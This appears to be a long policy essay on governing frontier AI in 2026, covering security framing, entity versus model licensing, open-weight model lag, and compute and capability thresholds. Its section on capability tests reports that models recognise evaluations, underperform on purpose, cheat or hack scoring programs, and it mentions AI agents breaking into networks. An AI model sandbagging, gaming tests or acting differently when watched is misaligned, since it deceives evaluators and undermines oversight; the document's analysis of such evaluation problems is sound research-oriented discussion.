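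Officials may also skip steps they would normally take first. Lin found that the Pentagon did this when it penalised Anthropic without first letting it respond. The June letter is a less certain example because Lutnick used an established procedure, but he applied it to remote access before Congress had decided whether to give his department that power. By contrast, the Biden-era rule on model weights was a general rule that every developer could read.

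Third, treating AI as a security emergency gives the executive wider discretion. After the partial exemption of 26 June, officials chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 without having published a test for becoming a "trusted partner". Courts tend to be cautious about interfering with such choices, as the D.C. Circuit was in April. The executive then resembles Wæver's opponent who can change the rules, though Lin's ruling in August showed that this power has limits.

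### Military use before civil safety

Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, focus mainly on safety engineering. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr helped found modern risk analysis during an actual arms race. He thought engineers should calculate the likelihood of an accident and society, through its representatives, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

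Once somebody has set a limit like that, engineers can design to it. Many industries use "safety integrity levels", which state how often a protective system may fail when needed. The strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the loosest allows at most one in 10. An engineer then writes a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets the limit in a particular setting.

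Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have borrowed these terms without the numbers that went with them. A developer may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. It may also test the model on general puzzles, which are a poor guide to how it will perform when an officer uses it to select targets. No legislature has set a limit for such uses, so the people who sell the system choose one. The justification Khlaaf and Myers West hear most often is that the United States must adopt AI faster than China.

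Their example is the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to develop a way to evaluate large general-purpose models for military use. They say it examined what the models could do but neglected the department's traditional safety methods. The department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and gave few details about how it would do any testing. The Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models had built-in security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations. Vice President JD Vance took the opposite attitude in 2025, saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

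A clearer example is the February 2026 dispute in which Amodei questioned Claude's reliability in lethal autonomous warfare. Engineers could have investigated his doubts by testing Claude and measuring how often it failed. Hegseth responded instead with an argument about authority, which may have been right but did not address Claude's reliability.

Khlaaf and Myers West document departures from good practice but don't trace any military accident to them. They also dismiss many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier in 2025 than after AISI's tests of cyberattacks. The history they recount complicates their case against security thinking, because the demanding standards they want to restore came largely from nuclear and defence work. Treating a system as vital to national defence can be a reason to test it very thoroughly. In their account, standards fall when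 officials think of defence as a race.

### National security as an argument against rules

Some people use the same race to argue against regulating AI at all. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to get ahead of its rival and can fix any problems after it has won.

He finds it in company lobbying as well as politics. In March 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could burden companies, weaken American competitiveness and harm national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with Washington instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, which now wants a licensing system or something close to one, urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. In May the House of Representatives passed a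 ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China.

Abiri sees something similar in China, where draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to obtain a licence before launching any service. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not debate such things in public.

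Giving up safeguards to keep a technological lead makes sense only if three assumptions hold. The lead must last, regulation must slow developers down substantially, and the lead must add more to national security than the missing rules take away. Abiri's best evidence is against the first. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains very little by giving up its safeguards. He is less convincing on the second assumption, because much of the research on whether rules help or hinder innovation concerns pollution, and its findings may not apply to AI. On the third, he argues that unregulated models would give tools for hacking and biological weapons to the adversaries the policy is meant to defeat.

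He also writes that equating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have resisted it, enacting frontier AI laws despite the race with China. By June 2026 the same administration that had promised to remove burdens on AI companies was citing national security to keep two American models away from foreign users. Officials and companies can invoke national security to demand control or to refuse it, and in both cases they use it to cut an ordinary argument short.

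### Distant dangers and present harms

Some critics also argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity make almost any smaller concern look trivial by comparison. Scholars use the term macrosecuritisation for framing an issue as a threat to the whole species.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette manufacturers of the 1950s. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, talk about future catastrophes to make discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms seem minor. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause. In September of that year, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had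 signed, and almost immediately afterwards praised the industry's voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, has no direct evidence that the executives planned this, and he thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working and kept telling it. His theory fits badly with the outcome in Europe, where the final AI Act gave developers of the largest models extra duties that a strategy of distraction would presumably have been meant to avoid.

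Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer more systematic evidence. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they found by searching two large academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers' claims were bold and poorly supported. Some papers assumed that a machine would become conscious or start to fear its own death, and few discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any real AI system depends on. They want researchers to pay more attention to how people build and use AI now, since any future catastrophe would have to start from there.

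The review's warning about the academic literature of its time is fair, but it is a poor guide to the whole field because it excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the debate. Their search also predates the cyber tests and break-ins of 2026. Because of those events, an official can now worry about dangerous AI without assuming anything about a machine's inner life, though the events don't make extinction likely.

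### When the threat is real and time is short

Wæver accepted that some threats need a forceful answer. A government facing an invasion, for example, needs troops. Supporters of security powers can say that a model able to break into weakly defended networks is also such a threat, at least when a hostile intelligence service has access to it. Critics cannot use their theory to refute this, because it explains how people come to accept something as a threat, not how serious the threat is. Whether the June controls were justified depends on what the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards made possible, and that evidence is not public.

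The critics find it harder to dismiss the argument for speed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who generally favour ordinary politics, concede that a national security approach can produce quick and effective action in particular settings. Lutnick's letter came three days after Anthropic launched the two models, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on frontier models until August 2026. A five-year process is too slow for a model that criminals could exploit this month, but an official who acts within three days has hardly any time to find out whether his informant is wrong.

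A risk-based approach is the critics' best answer, because it can draw attention to a danger without giving anyone emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that compulsory reports on training and tests are routine for drugs and aircraft. They expect that governments could not register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability without securitising AI. Later developments suggest that this is too pessimistic. New York will require large frontier developers to register, and the EU can evaluate a model and seek its recall, both under laws passed through the ordinary legislative process.

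An authority that manages AI as a risk rather than a threat may never have a clear reason to stop. A threat can end when the enemy gives up, but a risk may never fall to zero. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that people can come to accept insecurity as permanent and begin to police themselves. The EU's designations have a small version of this problem because they carry no expiry date.

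## The case against licensing models

Registration, testing and recall mostly apply to particular models, and so would a licence. Some critics think the model is the wrong thing to regulate, whether a safety agency or the Pentagon issues the licence. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build frontier models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into protecting the systems attackers might use a model against, such as hospital networks and power grids.

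The June letter to Anthropic shows one difficulty with naming models. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) pointed out that other laboratories also offered models with advanced cyber capabilities. A government that treated like cases alike should therefore have sent them letters too. Frazier wants Congress to write general rules instead.

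### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list dangers that a rule about models would miss. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Or it might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its internal safety systems. Neither case involves an application for a model licence that officials could refuse.

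Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that has no secret biological data and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a review on its own. Similarly, each model in a system of several hundred small models working in parallel might fall below the threshold.

A rule about models also has to define what counts as a new model, as SB 1047 tried to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a strict definition to make developers file paperwork for every minor change, and a loose one to miss large gains in ability. They also think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. But if dangerous capabilities were the trigger instead, they argue, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

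They prefer to compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. What a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. AI companies keep changing their products after release, so the bank does seem the closer match on this point.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. New York already uses annual revenue as part of its test, but a spending threshold would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, and expect that list to change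 more slowly than the list of leading models.

They do not choose among the possible duties, partly because they may disagree with each other. A light law would require a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, the company would have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever it called the result. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option would be inspections and operating licences like those in the nuclear industry.

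So their argument is compatible with licensing developers instead of models. A government could license a developer as it licenses a bank, then let it release models without seeking approval for each one. The developer would gain predictability but have more to lose in a dispute, because officials could stop all its work at once by suspending its licence.

A related proposal in 2026 would create a self-regulatory organisation for AI. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article reports that the executive branch is considering the idea. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. The obvious worry is regulatory capture, which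 the Lawfare article proposes to limit through the design of the body's governance.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier.

A small firm with a dangerous model is a much harder case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer". If only a few such firms existed, lawmakers could write a second set of rules for them. If dangerous models became common, governments might restrict who could possess or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions would threaten personal liberty, and doubt they would work without close cooperation between countries. They are much more confident in supporting massive investment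 to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Part of the problem already exists, because an American statute would have little power over Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, however much Z.ai spent.

### Harm at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, centre their policy on that investment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control of them. They expect most of AI's benefits and risks to come from deployment, when people use a model in a particular setting.

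One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Epic's tool is far simpler than Fable 5, but an examiner who relied on the developer's results would have approved it.

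Deliberate misuse also depends on context, as Anderljung and colleagues noted. An attacker who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a friendly email, while the harmful plan stays in the attacker's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training a model to refuse will always either block too much or let attackers through. They would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human attackers.

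The break-ins of 2026 count against part of this argument, because some happened during the developers' own tests, not while customers were using the models. Better defences at the target would still have helped. But somebody also has to supervise what happens inside the laboratory, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme provides for that better than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Why restriction might fail, and who would gain

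Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping dangerous products off the market. They accept that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company first. They oppose restriction because they think it would not last.

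Kapoor and Narayanan call restricting access to capable AI models nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort was enormously costly, but inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, and AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that the most capable models are "at most a few months" ahead of what is widely available. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted ones, and keep authority over each new release. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective, leaving a country that had neglected its defences vulnerable.

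Critics also worry that licensing would concentrate power. Developers of open-weight models could not easily meet a licence condition that required them to monitor users or withdraw a model, so a strict regime might leave the best AI with a few approved companies and the officials who approve them. The 2025 essay warned that nonproliferation would increase market concentration. The later essay adds that each new dual-use technology would bring similar demands for restriction, until the state had permanent control over what people may build, publish and research. It cites the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as an early sign of this.

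Frontier AI is already concentrated because so few companies can pay to develop it, and supporters of licensing can point this out in reply. But open models are among the main checks on those companies. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices or the government's list of trusted partners can run an open model such as GLM-5.2 on rented computers. A licensing requirement that kept such models off the market would remove that option.

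Narayanan and Kapoor also object on the basis of liberal political theory. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put many forecasts of AI catastrophe in that class. Funding for defence is less open to this objection. They also want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Protecting a hospital's network easily meets that standard, but one of their own suggestions does not. They favour open-source AI as a way to spread power, yet concede that it might release an uncontrollable superintelligence if the people who fear one are right.

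### What resilience involves

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists measures that protect democratic institutions, build the technical and legal means of defence, help regardless of how AI develops, or assume that AI stays under human control. For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals, small businesses and local government. Public programmes would pay outsiders who report flaws, as technology companies already do. In biology, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA and authorities would track dangerous materials, which would make an attack harder with or without a model's help.

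Their historical evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, yet they became mainly a defender's tool. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds the flaw and someone still has to build the attack, whereas AISI has watched models carry out an entire attack on a simulated network.

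Resilience also needs many institutions to act, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge is a weakness in the United States. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations would have to change their practices, whereas one official can impose a restriction in an afternoon by signing a letter to Anthropic. Kapoor and Narayanan think this difference explains much of the appeal of restriction, but they would rather repair ordinary government than work around it.

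It is possible to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policy without accepting their premise that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is not continuous with earlier inventions just because its effects are gradual at first. But its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because avoiding slowing defenders down matters even more when a technology is very powerful.

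### How long a restriction lasts

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model that scored highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

Epoch AI used a generous standard. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap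 by almost a factor of two, but warns that some of the difference may come from outside hosting services that run the open models badly.

AISI tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. It puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few networks. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on the short tasks than on the networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on both, and on the 32-step attack it also did worse than a second-rank closed model released seven months earlier.

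In the newest estimate, from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as high on an index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July.

| Published in 2026 | What the test measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
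| May | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| July | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| July | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, but an official considering a restriction needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with another general index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. CAISI, the American testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than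 the strongest closed American models. After a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, open models could take longer to catch up than past lags suggest.

### Whether a few months is enough

Supporters of licensing can accept these numbers and still want the delay. A software company with early access to a strong model could find and fix the worst flaws in its products in four months, before criminals had anything comparable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. While Executive Order 14409 was still a rumour, they wrote that voluntary testing before release was a fairly mild step that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare.

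Defenders who find a flaw must still get the repair to users. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to learn what was broken. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. If a restricted model helps defenders publish hundreds of repairs, attackers can use an open model to exploit the flaws on any machine that has not yet updated.

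A browser can update itself quickly, but a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve a change to its scanner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who says similarly that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that companies should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

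Papadatos's comparison also weakens the case for a short delay, because a hospital that can't change its defences in a week may not manage it in four months either. A restriction mostly helps organisations with skilled staff and software they control. Other organisations would need the slower investment that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend even if every American developer had to hold a licence. Large defenders got a head start without such a law in April, when Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public. A licensing requirement would add most where a developer did not want to delay release.

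## Do thresholds pick out the dangerous systems?

Licences, restrictions and disclosure duties all require someone to decide which systems they cover. A threshold can leave out a dangerous system or include a harmless one, and moving it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Supporters of licensing think thresholds are accurate enough to base a law on. Critics such as Ball and Ramakrishnan think the errors are too large, at least when the threshold applies to single models.

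### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that are used to process each token.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 of them, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to correct its errors. For every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction back to the previous layer, and how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. Each of those calculations takes about 2 more operations per parameter.

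Mistral says its Large 4 model has 49 billion active parameters, so training takes about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token. The model would cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, and the 10^26 threshold of California and New York at about 340 trillion. This calculation counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and may store several times as many parameters in total.

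Someone who doesn't know N or D can estimate the compute from the hardware instead. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Outsiders' estimates are much rougher than the developer's own. Epoch AI expects the estimates it labels "confident" in its database to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. If a "likely" estimate is 2 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, to 2 × 10^26, above the Californian one. For some secretive developers, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have designated a model that was below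 the European threshold.

Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide a partial check, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. Meters built into the chips would cover those, but Ansari thinks they still need years of research.

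### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln k years, which is about 2.1 years for k = 3 and 1.3 years for k = 6. An ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in January 2026 would then need 10^24 by early 2028 at the slower rate, or by spring 2027 at the faster one. In either case, a developer could then train a model with that ability using far less compute than the European threshold.

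Nobody knows very precisely how fast training is becoming more efficient. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, notes that there is little research on the rate and that estimates vary widely. He also denies that the threshold must fall just because training becomes more efficient. In his view, efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower it. Defenders may learn to cope with a given ability, and experience may show that some feared models are fairly harmless, in which case the regulator could even raise the threshold.

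The compute used to train frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, so a model that needed an exceptional budget in 2023 is an ordinary product a few years later. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that nobody would call frontier, while models below it gain the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

### How many models cross it

Epoch AI's current list has 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, plus 22 that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. It labels ten of the 33 "speculative". The list includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's video generator Veo 3.

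Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how this number would grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows give the number of models released by the end of each year, and the last gives only that year's releases.

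| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The newest of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from the middle of 2025, so the count can't be compared directly with the forecast of 45 for the end of that year. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and halfway between them is 34. The forecast was therefore about right up to the last date anyone can check, but that is little evidence about whether the total will reach the 77 they expected by the end of 2026.

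Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. But they had used data from the same years to build the model, which makes the test weaker. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result, forecasting about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. But both forecasts rely on the same database, so a gap in the data would affect both.

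The number of models the EU will have to supervise may differ from both forecasts, because some large Chinese models may never go on sale in Europe and lawyers could argue about whether a video generator is general-purpose. Even so, the European Commission has to expect a growing workload. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, this would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24.

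A regulator could also tie the threshold to the largest model so far. For example, every three months it could find the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The last row of the table shows that this would keep the workload steady at about 15 new models a year. This is because developers have used about ten times as much compute in total on models of a given size as on models a tenth of that size, so there are roughly equal numbers of each.

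A moving threshold has a serious drawback, because one company's huge training run would exempt its competitors from the rules. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would then have fallen below the threshold, even though Epoch AI counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the best models of its time. A model that can break into hospital networks also remains just as dangerous after someone trains a larger one.

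### What the training count leaves out

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is a simple way to gain ability without much training compute. A small model might take 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and get much of its ability from a teacher model that took 10^26. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then almost any model trained on a frontier system's output might count as a frontier model.

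Reuse raises the same difficulty. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it further starts with capabilities that someone else paid to develop. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its earlier V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. That is sensible for a forecast, but the difference between them may matter a lot to a regulator.

Users can also make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or connect it to tools. Running a model takes only the 2 forward operations per parameter and token, so a model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. For this model, that is about 10^19 operations, or a millionth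 of a 10^25 training run. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because long texts need extra operations that the formula leaves out. An attacker could therefore make a thousand attempts with about a thousandth of the training compute that would bring a new model into the class.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the European threshold nor Biden's order counts this kind of computation. For example, an ability might take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model must answer in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can sample many answers and reason at length. He concludes that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but aren't enough on their own for a regulatory system.

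To fill the gap, Ansari examines 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. He finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. None would be adequate against a government running the model on its own machines, and a user who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in protections. Most of these ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

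A developer can build a more capable model with less training compute than its last one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, as for post-training, when they refine its behaviour. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

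A saving of that size could take a model out of a legal class. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a tenth of that is below the European threshold. Epoch AI does not claim that GPT-5's training compute fell that far, and it regards the drop as temporary, because OpenAI was in a hurry and lacked the data and experiments to apply the new methods to a larger model. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

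The episode also makes it harder to say what a regulator should count. In 2024 Heim recommended counting only pre-training compute, because customers fine-tune models all the time and nobody could report every instance. This worked well enough while post-training was about 1 percent of the total. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1 percent to matching pre-training in eight months, and a regulator who counted only pre-training would miss half the compute.

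### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim argues that a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and that tests and the circumstances of use should then determine what the developer has to do. He compares it to the 3.5-ton limit above which some countries apply different rules to vehicles. A driver can check in advance whether a van is over the limit, and nobody claims that every heavier van is dangerous. Heim later developed the argument with Leonie Koessler. Kumar and Manning accept their conclusion that compute works as an initial filter.

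A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can protect a large model against theft from the first day of training. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold would usually make the model worse, but a developer could train a model to fail one particular test and lose almost nothing.

Heim thinks the imprecision of a compute threshold is partly an advantage. Evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas heavy use of compute is a reason to be cautious about a model's unknown abilities too.

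Using the threshold only as a filter for further testing limits the harm from false alarms much more than the harm from missed dangers. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses some time and money, but nobody examines a dangerous model that stays below it, however good the tests are. The gaps left by distillation, reuse and computation at the time of use all cause dangerous models to be missed.

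Heim replies that a regulator can set the threshold lower to leave a margin for post-training improvements, which he estimated in 2024 could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. He doubted that they would let a model skip several generations. He also argues that officials can learn from testing the largest models what smaller ones will soon be able to do. By the earlier arithmetic, an ability that first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP would appear in models trained with 10^25 FLOP one to two years later.

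The second reply is better, but it makes the threshold an early warning rather than a boundary around the dangerous models. That warning is shorter when a developer distils a new model straight away. Epoch AI expects any frontier ability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, partly because open models that fit on a personal computer are so close behind the frontier.

Some researchers would replace raw compute with "effective compute", which accounts for better methods as well as more operations. Heim thinks this is useful inside companies but too difficult to use in law. Someone would have to choose the performance measure, the result would come only after training, and publishing it would reveal a company's technical secrets.

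### What a capability test can show

A capability threshold measures dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on a proxy. If officials worry about cyberattacks, they can test whether a model can carry one out, and the result doesn't depend on how the developer trained it. A distilled model with a dangerous skill would cross the threshold, just as the model it was distilled from did.

Success in such a test is more informative than failure, because it shows that the model can break into at least the test network. A model that fails may lack the skill, or it may have needed better tools, a better prompt or more tokens. It may also have failed by chance. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker.

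The result also goes out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Most legal thresholds have no such provision, and companies usually keep improving a model after testing a particular version.

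Models that recognise tests cause a deeper problem. Test scenarios tend to have giveaways, such as invented company names, oddly tidy networks and a goal stated in the first line. A model that notices them may behave better than it would with a real customer, so evaluators underestimate how often it would do something harmful. It may also do worse on purpose, if its training has given it a reason to avoid a high score, and evaluators then miss a dangerous skill. Or it may look for a shortcut to the score, which makes it seem more skilled than it is. AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which shows that such shortcuts are common.

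Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare a model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests, and read its written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. But a realistic hacking test needs a realistic network, and connecting the model to real systems makes an accident more likely. Cheating is also ambiguous evidence. A model that hacks the scoring program to pass an easy exercise hasn't solved the exercise, though it has shown some hacking ability.

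### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

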